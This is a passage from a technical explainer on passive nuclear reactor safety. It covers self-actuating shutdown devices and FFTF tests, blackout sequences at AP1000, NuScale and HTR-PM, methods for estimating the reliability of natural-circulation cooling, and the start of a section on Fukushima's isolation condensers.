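Russian engineers had earlier developed a version for the smaller BN-600. They set it to fall at 60% of normal flow, so that the reactor could still run with two of its three cooling loops. If all the pumps lost power, the flow would take about 4 seconds to reach that level, and the rod would take about 6 more to enter the core. An ordinary safety rod takes 2 seconds in total. The engineers calculated that the slower rod would still keep the sodium leaving the core below 720°C, about 200°C short of boiling.

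The longest tests took place in BR-10, a small Russian fast reactor. One rod spent 218 days there and dropped 38 times, and another spent 1,020 days and dropped at least 116 times. Neither rod jammed, and the flow rates at which they rose and fell did not change. Only ten of each rod's drops happened with the reactor at power.

The rods in BR-10 floated up again when the flow recovered to 40–48% of normal. That would be dangerous in a power reactor, because restarting the pumps could lift the absorber out of the core. The BN-600 versions would float up only at roughly two to two and a half times their normal flow, so the drive has to lift them.

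These rods respond only to a loss of flow. If a control rod withdraws while the pumps are running, the sodium gets hotter but keeps flowing, and the floating rods stay up. *Reactor control and shutdown systems*, a chapter from a specialist website on fast reactors, makes this objection to BN-800's rods and adds that they don't suit a plant that varies its output to follow demand, which may need to reduce its flow in normal running. Deposits in the sodium channels can also change the flow at which a rod falls. A Curie-point latch would presumably respond to both a loss of flow and a control rod withdrawal.

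US companies designed similar devices in the 1970s, some with absorber balls instead of rods. Balls are less likely to get stuck in a distorted channel, but they can leak out or weld together. The US fast reactor programme ended before anyone tested these designs in a reactor.

### Liquid absorbers and melting seals

Lithium-6 absorbs neutrons strongly and is liquid at the temperatures of a running fast reactor. A lithium expansion module has a reservoir of lithium-6 in the hot sodium above the core and a narrow tube leading down through the fuel. Argon gas in the tube normally keeps the lithium out of the core. When the sodium gets hotter, the lithium expands down the tube and compresses the gas. The lithium retreats as the sodium cools, so the module resets itself.

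RAPID-L, a small Japanese reactor design intended for the Moon, has four fast-acting modules. Any three of them together would lower the reactivity by 2.3 cents for each degree of heating, up to a maximum of 50 cents, so they would reach their full effect after the sodium had warmed by about 22°C.

The lithium has to stay above a much lighter gas, and only surface tension keeps the two in place. If the lithium fell in a running reactor, it would cause an unnecessary shutdown. Engineers heated test tubes 6 to 12 millimetres wide to 900°C for an hour, and the lithium stayed up in all of them. But these tubes had no reservoir, so the lithium moved only a few millimetres, compared with 640 millimetres in the full design.

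RAPID-L also has 24 slower modules that keep some lithium in the core during normal operation. Cooling draws this lithium out and raises the power. This is useful for control but could add reactivity too quickly, so the designers insulated the reservoirs with a vacuum.

A related design replaces one fuel pin in each assembly with a tube in which expanding potassium pushes lithium up into the core. In simulations, a reactor with these tubes survived a loss of flow and settled at about 750°C. The liquid responds to changes in sodium temperature after a delay of just over a second, which can make the power swing up and down if the device adds too much negative reactivity per degree. Designers can avoid this by choosing a weaker response, but the reactor then settles at a higher temperature.

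Other devices use a seal that melts. In a lithium injection module, gas pressure drives the lithium into the core within 0.24 seconds of the seal melting, faster than a rod can fall. An aluminium seal melts at 660°C and a copper–nickel one at 1,240°C. The French company AREVA proposed a similar device, with pebbles of boron carbide, another strong absorber, resting on an aluminium layer above the fuel. In one simulated loss of flow, the power rose out of control after 37 seconds without the device, and after 158 seconds with it in a quarter of the fuel assemblies. Fitting it in at least half of them prevented the runaway.

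A melting seal works only once, so nobody can test the unit installed in the reactor. Engineers have to test identical units and trust that years of heat and radiation won't change the installed ones. For AREVA's device, the IAEA also leaves open what would happen if a few assemblies released their pebbles by accident.

### Gas expansion modules and the FFTF tests

A gas expansion module is a hollow tube, closed at the top and open at the bottom, that stands just outside the fuel and contains no absorber. While the pumps run, pressure pushes sodium up the tube, above the top of the fuel, and compresses the gas inside. That sodium scatters some escaping neutrons back into the core. When the pumps stop, the gas expands and pushes the sodium down, so more neutrons escape and reactivity falls.

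Engineers tested nine of these modules in 1986 at the Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF), a 400 MW sodium-cooled reactor in Washington State. The reactor used oxide fuel, which makes a loss of flow harder to survive than metal fuel does, and the modules were meant to compensate.

The staff first measured the modules' effect with the reactor slightly subcritical. Lucoff's *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility* (1987) reports that stopping the pumps at 227°C changed the reactivity by −$1.31, or 14.5 cents per module. A calculation had given 19.2 cents per module, about a third too high. The modules acted sooner when the sodium was hotter, because the warmer gas kept the sodium level closer to the top of the fuel before the pumps stopped.

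The staff also checked that natural circulation could cool the core, and they installed thermometers that responded in about three seconds. The normal ones took about four minutes, too slow for a test in which temperatures peaked and fell within minutes. Finally, the staff removed the automatic scram that normally follows a pump trip, but they revised the rest of the protection system to give comparable protection.

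In July 1986 the staff ran the reactor at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of full power and each time switched off the main pumps without a scram. Small backup motors, called pony motors, kept the flow at 9% or more, and the highest temperature was about 493°C. The staff then repeated the tests with the pony motors off, so that only natural circulation cooled the core, and added a run at 45% power. The highest temperature was 509°C, in the run from 50% power.

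In the runs without pony motors, the temperature peaked twice. It first rose sharply because the flow fell before the sodium in the modules had dropped far enough to have much effect. As the modules took effect, the power fell faster than the flow and the core cooled. The temperature then rose again, more slowly, as the sodium neared the bottom of the core and the modules' effect levelled off. It reached its second peak after the flow had steadied, while the power continued to fall.

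Before the tests, the staff predicted the temperatures with a computer model called IANUS, which treated the whole core as a single channel. For the run from 50% power with natural circulation, the predicted temperatures were higher than the measured ones for two reasons. The model used a worth of −$1.46 for the modules, but the test suggested about −$1.60. And with only one channel, the model couldn't represent how natural circulation shifts flow between fuel assemblies.

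SASSYS, a more detailed model with six channels, came closer. It calculated a peak of 532°C, which was only 22°C too high but about 40 seconds late, and it did not reproduce the detailed changes in reactivity. The staff ran SASSYS after the test, so its result was not a true prediction. Both models overestimated the temperature, which is the safer direction for an error.

The FFTF tests show that the modules can shut down an oxide-fuelled reactor from half power, but not that they would do so from full power. After a shutdown from full power, oxide fuel could add back nearly as much reactivity as the modules removed. The tests also revealed little about how the FFTF would behave without the modules, because the modules' effect was much larger than that of the expanding core. Lucoff recommended further tests without them.

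The modules work at the edge of the core, so they have less effect in a large reactor, where a smaller share of the neutrons reaches the edge. Like floating rods, they do nothing if the core overheats while the pumps are running. If one leaked, gas could enter the core and raise the reactivity. Restarting the pumps also reverses the modules' effect, which would add more than $1 of reactivity at the FFTF, so the control rods need to be inserted first.

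| Device | Trigger | Response time | How it resets | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie-point latch (JSFR) | Sodium at about 660°C | 12–13 seconds after the pumps stop, plus the rod's fall (simulated) | Drive lifts the rod | Holding test in Joyo; demonstration in sodium |
| Curie-point switch (Karlsruhe) | Sodium at about 600°C | Under 2 seconds after the sodium passes the limit | Coil lifts the weight; drive lifts the rod | Eight switches in KNK-II |
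| Floating rod (BN-600 design) | Flow below 60% | 9–10 seconds after the pumps stop | Drive lifts the rod | More than 150 drops of similar rods in BR-10 |
| Lithium expansion module | Hotter sodium | Gradual, as the reservoir heats | By itself, on cooling | Tubes in a furnace |
| Lithium injection module | Melted seal | 0.24 seconds after the seal melts | Cannot be reset | Specimens heated slowly |
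| Gas expansion module | Loss of pump pressure | As the pumps slow down | By itself, when the pumps restart | FFTF, up to 50% power |

### Freeze plugs that drain the fuel

A melting plug can also release the fuel itself. In many molten salt reactors, the fuel is a hot liquid salt with uranium dissolved in it. A pipe leads from the bottom of the reactor to tanks below, and a cooler keeps a short plug of salt frozen in the pipe. If the cooling stops, heat from the surrounding salt and metal melts the plug, and the fuel drains out by gravity. The chain reaction can't continue in the tanks because of their shape and, in many designs, because they contain no moderator. The tanks can also be designed to shed decay heat passively.

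Oak Ridge National Laboratory used this principle in the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, which ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969 at up to about 8 MW. Its "freeze valve" was a flattened section of pipe with cooling air blowing over it. The valve took roughly 10 to 15 minutes to thaw, far too slow for a scram, so the reactor also had three control rods that could drop into the core. Water boiling in tubes inside the drain tanks carried away the decay heat, but the condensers that turned the steam back into water needed their own cooling water, so the tanks weren't fully passive.

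A simple formula shows why the shape of the plug matters. If heat enters from one side and has to pass through the salt that has already melted, the melting time is roughly:

time = density × heat of melting × thickness² / (2 × conductivity × temperature difference)

If its hot side is 150°C above the melting point, a plug of fluoride salt 1 centimetre thick melts in about four and a half minutes, but one 5 centimetres thick takes almost two hours. These estimates use round figures for the salt: a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, 400,000 joules to melt each kilogram, and a conductivity of 1 watt per metre per degree. Heat conducted through the metal pipe would speed up melting, while a layer of still salt between the plug and the hot fuel would slow it down. Flattening the pipe also speeds up melting because the heat has less salt to cross.

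Even after the plug melts, the fuel may not drain completely. Salt can freeze again in a cold stretch of pipe, or debris can block the line. The tank also needs enough empty space, which the discharge pipes at Browns Ferry lacked, and a way for gas to escape as the salt flows in. A brief fault in the cooler can drain the reactor unnecessarily. If the cooler is strong enough to keep the plug frozen while the core overheats, the fuel stays in the reactor until something switches the cooler off.

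The European Molten Salt Fast Reactor concept and the design published by the company ThorCon both include a frozen plug and a drain tank. Terrestrial Energy's Integral Molten Salt Reactor has neither, and instead keeps the fuel in the reactor vessel and removes decay heat through the vessel wall, much as the helium-cooled reactors do. This avoids the risk of a slow or incomplete drain, but the vessel and its surroundings have to handle all the decay heat.

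## How passive are the plants described as passive?

The devices in the previous section trigger themselves. Vendors also describe several commercial reactors as passive, but many of the safety systems in these plants start only after a signal arrives and a valve opens. Under the IAEA's definitions, such a system can still be passive, but only in the lowest of four categories.

### Four categories

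The IAEA ranks passive equipment by how much it can do without:

| Category | Outside signal | Moving mechanical parts | Moving fluid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Metal cladding that holds fission products in the fuel |
| B | No | No | Yes | Water that circulates naturally through a heat exchanger in a pool |
| C | No | Yes | Sometimes | A tank of pressurized water behind a check valve |
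| D | Yes | Yes | Usually | Control rods that fall when trip logic releases them |

By this ranking, a lithium expansion module would be in category B and a floating absorber rod in category C. The IAEA calls category D "passive execution/active initiation" and requires that the energy to start the system come from a store such as a battery or compressed gas, and that any valve that starts it need to move only once.

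The ordinary scram in a water-cooled reactor meets this description, so the rods and breakers at Salem would count as a passive system. A higher category doesn't mean higher reliability, and the IAEA notes that a lower-category system isn't necessarily less desirable.

A cooling loop shows why a designer might choose category D. A loop without a valve has nothing that can stick, but it would draw heat from the reactor whenever the reactor was running. A closed valve prevents that heat loss, but something then has to open it.

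### A blackout at an AP1000

Westinghouse's AP1000 is a large pressurized water reactor that produces about 3,400 MW of heat. Four units in China entered commercial operation in 2018 and early 2019, and two in the US state of Georgia followed in 2023 and 2024. The design's only safety-grade alternating current is converted from battery power. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, the reactor's active safety valves either run on battery power, move to a safe position when they lose compressed air, or are check valves.

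If the plant loses its grid connection and its standby diesel generators don't start, the rods drop, the coolant pumps stop, and batteries power the instruments and protection computers. According to the NRC's *Instrumentation and Controls*, the coolant then circulates naturally and carries heat to the steam generators, where the remaining water boils away because the feedwater has stopped.

In Westinghouse's *AP1000 Plant Passive Safety Systems and Timeline for Station Blackout*, the falling water level in a steam generator starts the main passive cooling system after about two minutes. The start signal requires low readings from two of the four level channels on either steam generator, according to the NRC's *Instrumentation and Control Systems*. The signal opens air-operated valves at the outlet of a heat exchanger, a bank of tubes in a large water tank inside the containment. Hot water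 from the reactor then rises to the heat exchanger, cools in the tubes and sinks back to the reactor. The inlet valve is motor-operated but normally already open.

The outlet valves also open if they lose air pressure, so this step is fail-safe against that loss. If they open by mistake during normal operation, the protection system trips the reactor.

The water in the tank heats up until it boils, which takes about 2 hours according to the NRC training manual *Passive Core Cooling System*, but 5 hours according to Westinghouse. The time depends on the water's starting temperature and how well it mixes, so the two figures may rest on different assumptions. The steam pushes open vents in the tank's roof and fills the containment, a steel shell inside a concrete building.

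Rising pressure in the containment produces another two-out-of-four signal, which opens valves below a water tank on the building's roof. The water runs down the outside of the steel containment shell, and air flowing past by natural convection helps it evaporate. Inside, the steam condenses on the cooled steel and runs down into a gutter.

In normal operation, the gutter drains to a sump at the bottom of the containment. The signal that starts the heat exchanger also closes valves in this drain, so the water overflows into the tank, where it can absorb more heat. If the drain valves stayed open, the tank would gradually lose its water.

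The reactor coolant shrinks as it cools, and the low level in the pressurizer opens the valves on two core makeup tanks. The valves also open if they lose air or electricity. Cold water containing boron then flows into the reactor and keeps it subcritical as it cools, even if one control rod is stuck fully out.

### What happens when the batteries run low

The next step, releasing pressure from the reactor, depends on the batteries. The AP1000 does this with 20 valves arranged in four stages. The first three stages have 12 normally closed valves with battery-powered motors. The fourth has four squib valves, each opened by an explosive charge and in line with a normally open motor-operated valve. A squib valve needs signals from two separate cabinets to fire, so a fault in one cabinet should not open the valve and let coolant escape.

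These valves are energize-to-actuate, like the emergency pumps described earlier, and their batteries last 24 hours. Sensors at the battery chargers detect the loss of alternating current. Shortly before the 24 hours are up, a timer opens the first stage while the batteries still have enough charge. The second and third stages open after set delays. The fourth also requires a low level in a core makeup tank and low pressure in the reactor.

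As the pressure falls, other water supplies can reach the core:

- Two accumulators, tanks of water under compressed nitrogen, begin to empty through check valves at about 48 bar.
- The large tank in the containment drains into the reactor by gravity after squib valves open and the pressure is low enough for the check valves behind them to open.
- Water that has collected at the bottom of the containment flows back through further squib valves. The timer opens two of these four return paths in advance.

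Westinghouse says in its timeline that the plant reaches a safe shutdown condition at 36 hours, and does not mention the depressurization. According to the NRC manual, the heat exchanger alone can bring the coolant down to about 216°C in 36 hours, while depressurization brings it to about 121°C within 24 hours. Both temperatures are above the 93°C limit for cold shutdown.

A Westinghouse conference paper, *AP1000 severe accident features and post-Fukushima considerations*, claims that the passive systems work for more than three days without AC or DC power. This is plausible if the coolant system is intact, because the heat exchanger's valves open without power and the water circulates in a closed loop. But a reactor that is losing water eventually has to depressurize, and the valves for that need batteries. According to the NRC manual, a reactor leaking 38 litres a minute, which the plant's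 operating rules allow, can go at least 10 hours before it depressurizes.

### What has to be replenished

After 72 hours, the roof tank needs more water. Operators start small "ancillary" diesel generators to power pumps, instruments and control room lighting. The pumps move water from a ground-level storage tank to the roof tank and the used fuel pool. In Westinghouse's timeline, that pool begins to boil after about three hours, and water flows into it by gravity from an adjacent pit until the 72 hours are up.

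On-site equipment can keep this going until about day seven. After that, someone has to bring diesel fuel if the power is still out, and get more water from other tanks, the sea or off the site.

Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) puts the power needed after three days at about 28 kilowatts. By the Way–Wigner formula, the reactor is still producing about 11 MW of decay heat then, roughly 400 times as much. The pumps only lift the water, and evaporation removes the heat. Removing all of it by evaporation would take roughly 400 tonnes of water a day.

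The 72 hours come from NRC licensing guidance, under which the tank inside the containment should last at least that long after a scram without a refill. In the same plant, the batteries for the pressure-release valves last 24 hours, while the water inside the containment may not need topping up for about a month, even if the containment leaks at the highest rate allowed.

### Why "walkaway safe" is misleading

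These different limits show why the IAEA prefers to state how long a grace period lasts. In 1991 its specialists noted that nobody had intended "walkaway safe" to mean that staff could leave after an accident, but that people could easily take it that way. A stated grace period makes clear when staff have to act.

In 2023 the IAEA described a "walk away safe" plant as one that relies entirely on passive systems indefinitely and needs no operator action. The AP1000 doesn't meet that description because someone has to refill its roof tank. Westinghouse claims that cooling can continue indefinitely if operators supply water after the first 72 hours.

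A grace period also depends on the equipment being intact and free of tampering. The IAEA's warning about structural failure and willful interference applies to several parts of the AP1000. A hole in the containment would let out steam that would otherwise return to the tank as water. A leak in the roof tank would shorten the 72-hour grace period.

Someone could also close the heat exchanger's inlet valve, which is normally open. The start signal overrides a command to close it, which protects against operator mistakes or a faulty control computer. The override would not help if the person had also disconnected the valve's motor, because a motor-operated valve stays where it is without power.

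### A smaller water reactor and a gas-cooled one

NuScale, a US company, has designed a small pressurized water reactor in which the coolant circulates naturally even at full power, so it has no main coolant pumps that could fail. Each reactor produces 77 MW of electricity and sits inside its own steel containment vessel in a shared pool of water. The NRC certified an earlier 50 MW version in 2023 and approved the 77 MW version in May 2025, but no NuScale plant has operated yet.

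If a NuScale plant loses power, its control rods drop and valves close the normal steam and feedwater lines. Other valves open two cooling loops, in which steam from the steam generators condenses in pipes in the reactor pool and the water flows back by gravity. If the reactor needs more cooling, vent valves release steam into the containment vessel. The steam condenses on the vessel's cold wall, and the water returns to the reactor through recirculation valves lower down.

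Electricity holds the vent and recirculation valves closed, so they open when it fails, unlike the AP1000's pressure-release valves. However, a mechanical block keeps the recirculation valves closed until the pressure has dropped. In 2018 the NRC accepted that the design did not need safety-grade electrical power. It still has batteries, partly to keep these valves closed during a short power cut when they don't need to open.

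This arrangement created a different problem. Boron stays behind when water boils, so the condensed steam contains very little of it. If too much of that water reached the core at once, it could restart the chain reaction, a concern the ACRS raised in 2020. The 77 MW version therefore stores solid boron in the containment vessel, where the condensed steam dissolves it.

HTR-PM, the Chinese helium-cooled plant whose cooling tests appear above, entered commercial operation in December 2023. The IAEA describes it as the first completed example of a type whose safety case relies on neither coolant circulation nor the coolant itself. The core is tall and narrow, produces little power for its volume, and sits in an uninsulated steel vessel, so heat can leave through the vessel wall without any valve opening. The IAEA places conduction and radiation from the core in category A, natural circulation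 in the cooling system around the vessel in category B, and the scram in category D.

| | AP1000 | NuScale, 77 MW | HTR-PM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping fission | Trip signal, breakers, falling rods | Trip signal, breakers, falling rods | Trip signal, falling rods; absorber balls as a second system |
| Starting decay heat removal | Valves at the heat exchanger, in the gutter drain and below the roof tank | Valves that isolate the steam generators and open the cooling loops | None |
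| Dealing with a leak | Pressure-release valves, squib valves, check valves | Vent and recirculation valves | Valves that isolate and drain a leaking steam generator |
| Role of batteries | Open the pressure-release and squib valves | Hold the vent and recirculation valves closed | Not needed for heat to leave the core |
| First action to continue cooling | Refill the roof tank after 72 hours | None, according to the company | None, if the cooling system around the vessel stays intact |

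The company claims that the NuScale reactor can cool itself indefinitely without operators, power or added water. This amounts to calling it "walkaway safe", so the IAEA's advice to state which accidents and conditions such a claim covers applies here too.

### The case for having fewer active parts

Designers acknowledge that their plants contain valves. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Nuclear Power Plant* says the safety systems use no pumps, fans, diesels or chillers, but do use "a few simple valves". "A few" is an understatement, since the plant has 20 valves for releasing pressure alone. Oriani (2012), presenting the design for Westinghouse, made the stronger argument that the valves align once and the systems need no support after that.

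Suppose, for illustration, that a pump fails on average once in 10,000 hours of running. Over 30 days, it has about a 7% chance of stopping. If there are two such pumps and either is enough, the chance that both fail is about 0.5%, assuming their failures are independent and nobody repairs them. A single valve with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking would be more reliable than the pair, because it only has to open once.

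A pump also needs electricity, cooling water and often ventilation, and each of these can fail. Removing the pump removes all those failures, along with mistakes by the people who would run it. The AP1000's designers aimed to eliminate operator actions "rather than automate" them, according to a description published by APCNEAN, an Argentine association of nuclear professionals. Eliminating an action removes the chance that a person or an automatic system will get it wrong.

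This advantage doesn't cover the start of an accident, when one cause could still disable several valves or the signals that open them. The AP1000's designers tried to limit this risk by using different types of valve for the heat exchanger and the core makeup tanks, and two designs of squib valve for the return paths from the containment. The signals come from protection computers, and their reliability is hard to estimate, as the US failure records described earlier showed. So a separate system that works differently can also trip the reactor and start the heat exchanger and the core makeup tanks, although the NRC does not class it as safety-related.

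## How reliable is cooling driven by small natural forces?

After the valves in a passive cooling system open, the coolant still has to circulate fast enough to carry the heat away. Only the small difference in density between hot and cold fluid moves it. If the flow is too weak, the core can overheat even though every component works, which engineers call functional failure. Fault trees like those for scram systems can't be used to estimate how likely this is, because they include only failed parts.

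### How hard natural circulation pushes

The pressure that drives natural circulation is:

driving pressure = density difference × gravity × height

The height is the vertical distance between the place where the fluid gains heat and the place where it loses it. Suppose the cold water is 50 kg/m³ denser than the hot water, and the cooler is 10 metres above the core. The driving pressure is then:

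50 × 9.81 × 10 = 4,905 pascals, or about 4.9 kilopascals (kPa)

This is the pressure under half a metre of cold water. The main coolant pumps of a large pressurized water reactor typically supply several hundred kilopascals, very roughly a hundred times as much.

Natural circulation also has to remove much less heat than the pumped flow does in normal operation, because the core produces only a few percent of its full power after a scram. Friction in a pipe grows roughly with the square of the flow, so a hundredth of the pressure can drive about a tenth of the flow.

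The flow also corrects itself to some extent. If something restricts it, the water spends longer in the core and gets hotter, which increases the density difference. For a fixed amount of heat, the driving pressure is proportional to heat ÷ flow, and friction is proportional to resistance × flow². Setting the two equal gives:

flow³ is proportional to heat ÷ resistance

Doubling the resistance therefore reduces the flow by only about 21%, although the water heats up 26% more on its way through the core.

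In a 2009 test at Phénix, a French sodium-cooled reactor, the staff scrammed the reactor, stopped the main pumps and let natural circulation cool the core. French engineers calculated that the sodium flow through the core fell from about 1,240 kilograms a second before the pumps stopped to 26, and later recovered to 62, according to the IAEA's *Progress in Methodologies for the Assessment of Passive Safety System Reliability* (2014).

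### What can use up the margin

Engineers at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in India simulated an isolation condenser, a bank of tubes in a pool of water above a reactor. Steam from the reactor condenses in the tubes, and the water runs back down by gravity. The engineers counted the condenser as having failed if its heat removal or flow stayed more than 20% below the reference value for over 100 seconds. Changing one condition at a time gave these failure points:

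| Condition | Normal value | Value at which the condenser failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gas mixed with the incoming steam | None | 10% |
| Initial pool temperature | 30°C | 52°C |
| Pool water level | 4.3 metres | 2.33 metres |
| Valve on the return pipe | Fully open | 1% open |
| Reactor pressure | 70 bar | 25 bar |

The condenser also failed when 5% gas, a reactor pressure of 50 bar and a pool level of 2.68 metres occurred together, although none of these smaller changes would have caused failure alone.

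Gases such as air and hydrogen don't condense, so they collect in the tubes and keep steam away from the cold metal. Deposits on the tubes, called fouling, insulate them. A warm pool absorbs less heat, and stratification can make this worse because hot water collects near the surface. A pool that is cool on average may still be too warm around the upper tubes.

A partly open valve adds friction, but the simulated condenser failed only when the valve was almost shut. Small leaks and tilting the inlet pipe by 1 to 5 degrees made little difference. In this model, the system was less sensitive to restricted flow than to poor heat transfer, as the cube-root relationship above suggests.

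### RMPS: running a model many times

In the late 1990s, Italian engineers developed a method called REPAS (Reliability Evaluation of Passive Safety Systems), which varied the uncertain conditions in a computer model to see how often the cooling failed. It needed many slow calculations. A European project then developed it into RMPS (Reliability Methods for Passive Safety Functions), which includes ways to reduce the number of calculations.

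Argentina's atomic energy commission, CNEA, applied an enhanced version to a model resembling CAREM-25, a small Argentine pressurized water reactor. CNEA's engineers worked through these steps:

1. **Define success.** In a station blackout, the isolation condenser had to keep the reactor's pressure below the level at which its safety valves open.
2. **Choose the uncertain parameters.** The engineers chose 17, including decay heat, pool temperature, fouling and the rate of heat transfer in the condenser.
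3. **Assign a probability distribution to each.** Experts judged how likely different values were. For example, they let the heat-transfer rates range from half to one and a half times the expected value.
4. **Run the model many times.** The engineers ran RELAP5, a program that simulates flow and heat in a reactor, with 100 random combinations of values. The condenser succeeded every time.
5. **Fit a cheaper model.** They fitted a simple formula to the results, which could then test a million more combinations quickly.
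6. **Estimate the failure probability.** They counted how many of the million combinations failed.

The fifth step is necessary because 100 successful runs prove fairly little. If the chance of failure were 5%, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The runs therefore show, with 99% confidence, that the condenser fails less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 times would take about 4,600 runs without a failure, and a single run of such a program can take several hours.

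The cheaper model was a linear formula:

margin = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₇x₁₇

Each x is the value of one parameter, and each b is a fitted constant. The margin is the condenser's heat removal divided by the minimum needed to keep the safety valves closed, so a value below 1 means failure. The engineers used the formula to find the combinations of parameter values closest to failure, ran those in RELAP5, and then refitted the formula.

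They did all this with three versions of the RELAP5 model, which differed only in how they divided up the steam space at the top of the reactor:

| Sections in the steam space | Failures per million, first fit | Failures per million, third fit | Upper estimate of failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8,875 | 1,416 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| Two | 4,965 | 784 | 0.9 in 1,000 |
| Seven | 1,407 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |

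The highest estimate is 150 times the lowest, although both are for the same reactor and use the same 17 distributions. CNEA considered the most detailed version the most realistic, because in the other two, liquid water entered the condenser and partly flooded it. Each upper estimate has a stated confidence of 99%, which accounts for random sampling error but not for mistakes in the model. The engineers left out trapped gas because of limitations in RELAP5, though they expected its effect to be minor over the short period they studied.

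### APSRA: tracing problems back to components

BARC's own method, APSRA (Assessment of Passive System Reliability), is based on the idea that buoyancy itself never fails, so if the flow is too weak, a component fault must have changed the conditions the flow depends on. For example, the pool gets too warm because its cooling system has failed, or gas builds up because a vent valve is stuck.

The engineers first use a program such as RELAP5 to find the combinations of conditions at which the cooling fails. These combinations form a "failure surface", which the engineers check against experiments where they can. They then identify which valves, pumps or controllers could push conditions past that surface, and combine the failure probabilities of those components in a fault tree.

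For the isolation condenser in the first table, BARC calculated 3.8 failures per 1,000 demands. The engineers did not know what would cause the deviations in a real plant of this type, so they assumed the causes and used generic component data. They also left out low reactor pressure as a cause on its own because they considered a drop below 25 bar unrealistic. The result demonstrates the method and is not an estimate for any actual plant.

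An analysis of a similar condenser by ENEA, an Italian research agency, gives BARC's approach some support. ENEA estimated the frequency of losing flow in the whole system at 1.4 in 1,000 per year. Most of that, 1.2 in 1,000, came from a single valve that refills the pool.

### Why the two results can't be ranked

CNEA's figures cover only failures of the physical process, while BARC's come from failures of components. The two sets also concern different reactors and define failure differently. Neither set measures the probability of core damage, because a safety valve can open, or heat removal can fall by 20%, without harming the fuel.

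Changing the definition of failure can even reverse a conclusion. Another analysis in the IAEA report covered a sodium-cooled reactor in which two passive cooling loops worked for two hours after a scram and only one worked after that. Running the main pumps for the first four hours raised the chance of exceeding one set of temperature limits from 0.13% to 2.2%, because the pumps spread the heat through the sodium and the passive loops removed less of it early on. But running the pumps reduced the chance of exceeding a stricter set of limits from 80% to 11%, because it kept the fuel cladding cooler just after the scram.

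The developers also disagreed about what they were measuring. At an IAEA meeting in 2006, the French atomic energy commission (CEA), which supported RMPS, argued that a system cooled by natural circulation has a reliability only in a particular accident. BARC disagreed. CEA also argued that the physical process can fail when every condition starts within its design range, and can succeed when some conditions start outside it. APSRA doesn't allow for either possibility.

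*A review*, an article by researchers at BARC, objects in turn to how RMPS treats conditions such as reactor pressure. A control system normally keeps the pressure within a narrow range, so a large deviation probably means that something has broken, which an arbitrary probability distribution doesn't represent. CEA itself considered the two methods complementary, and each side's objections seem to identify something the other method leaves out.

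### How far to trust the probabilities

**Experts choose many of the distributions.** The IAEA calls the lack of clear rules and validated data for choosing them a weak point. RMPS's developers reply that a distribution reflects what people know at the time and can change with new evidence, and that sensitivity analysis shows which choices matter most. In CNEA's study, the choices for decay heat and fouling mattered most. But very rare failures depend on extreme values, which experts know least about. CNEA's distributions all stopped at fixed limits, so the calculation excluded tubes dirtier than the experts had allowed for.

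**The models may be wrong.** Programs like RELAP5 have long been used to model pumped cooling, but *A review* questions whether they suit natural circulation, where the flow is slow, sometimes unstable and often in more than one direction. In one comparison with experiments, RELAP5 overestimated heat transfer in horizontal condenser tubes when the steam contained a lot of air. This error would make a passive condenser look more reliable than it is.

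The Phénix test shows that varying the inputs doesn't necessarily reveal such errors. CEA's engineers ran their model 100 times, varying 13 uncertain parameters. For the temperature of the primary sodium entering the heat exchangers, 90% of the results fell within a band less than 10°C wide, but the model underestimated that temperature for most of the test. It predicted the core outlet temperature better, although it overestimated the peak.

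**There are few full-scale measurements.** APSRA deals with model error by comparing its calculations with experiments, but these must be run under conditions close to failure. The IAEA's four-year project to find a common method concluded mainly that engineers needed more data on flow and heat transfer.

**Parameters may depend on each other.** A pool that has been boiling is both hotter and emptier than usual. As with the trip channels described earlier, treating the two conditions as independent would greatly underestimate how often they occur together. Analysts can include such links in RMPS if they know about them. CEA treated all 13 of its Phénix parameters as independent.

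**Conditions change during an accident.** A basic fault tree treats a valve as either working or failed, but a real valve may open partway or deteriorate over several hours. *A review* criticizes both methods for this, including BARC's own. It recommends simulations in which components can fail gradually and affect each other, though these take even more computing time.

### Recent guidance

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US-based research organization for the power industry, tried to combine the existing methods in guidance published in 2025. *EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis* (Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and the review that preceded it. The review found that how uncertainty is handled can change an estimate by orders of magnitude, as it did in CNEA's three models.

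EPRI's procedure responds to several of the criticisms above. Analysts must at least consider which parameters might be linked. They also have to try different physical models within the program, and use cautious assumptions if the choice of model dominates the result. They then estimate component failures and physical failures separately and combine them:

total = 1 − (1 − component failure) × (1 − physical failure)

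For example, probabilities of 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000 would give a total of about 3 in 1,000. This is simple to add to an existing safety assessment, but the formula assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent. *A review* had already criticized the same step in RMPS, because a worn or partly failed component may itself weaken the flow.

EPRI has tried the procedure on a simplified passive system for cooling a containment. According to Thornsbury and colleagues, regulators usually accept such calculations only as supporting evidence, and pay more attention to whether a design has adequate margin than to the exact probability.

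The calculations are probably better suited to comparing designs, because an error in the model is likely to affect both versions similarly. CNEA made such a comparison for a small leak during a blackout, when the condenser has to lower the pressure enough for tanks of pressurized water to empty into the reactor. In 5 of 100 random runs, the water level fell below the top of the core. Some of these runs were more severe than the "conservative" case that experts had chosen. When the tank pressure was raised by 25%, none of 100 new runs failed, and the estimated failure probability fell to about a tenth of its earlier value.

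## When does a fail-safe response make an accident worse?

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had two isolation condensers, the kind of passive cooler in the calculations above. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, they removed very little heat, partly because a system that protects against broken pipes had closed some of their valves when it lost power.

### A protection against broken pipes

An isolation condenser needs no pump, but the water around its tubes boils away. The American Nuclear Society estimates that a full tank lasts about eight hours.

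Each condenser at Unit 1 had four valves, numbered in the order that steam and water passed through them. Valves 1 and 4 were inside the containment and ran on alternating current (AC). Valves 2 and 3 were outside it and ran on direct current (DC) from batteries. Normally only valve 3 was closed, and opening it started the cooling.

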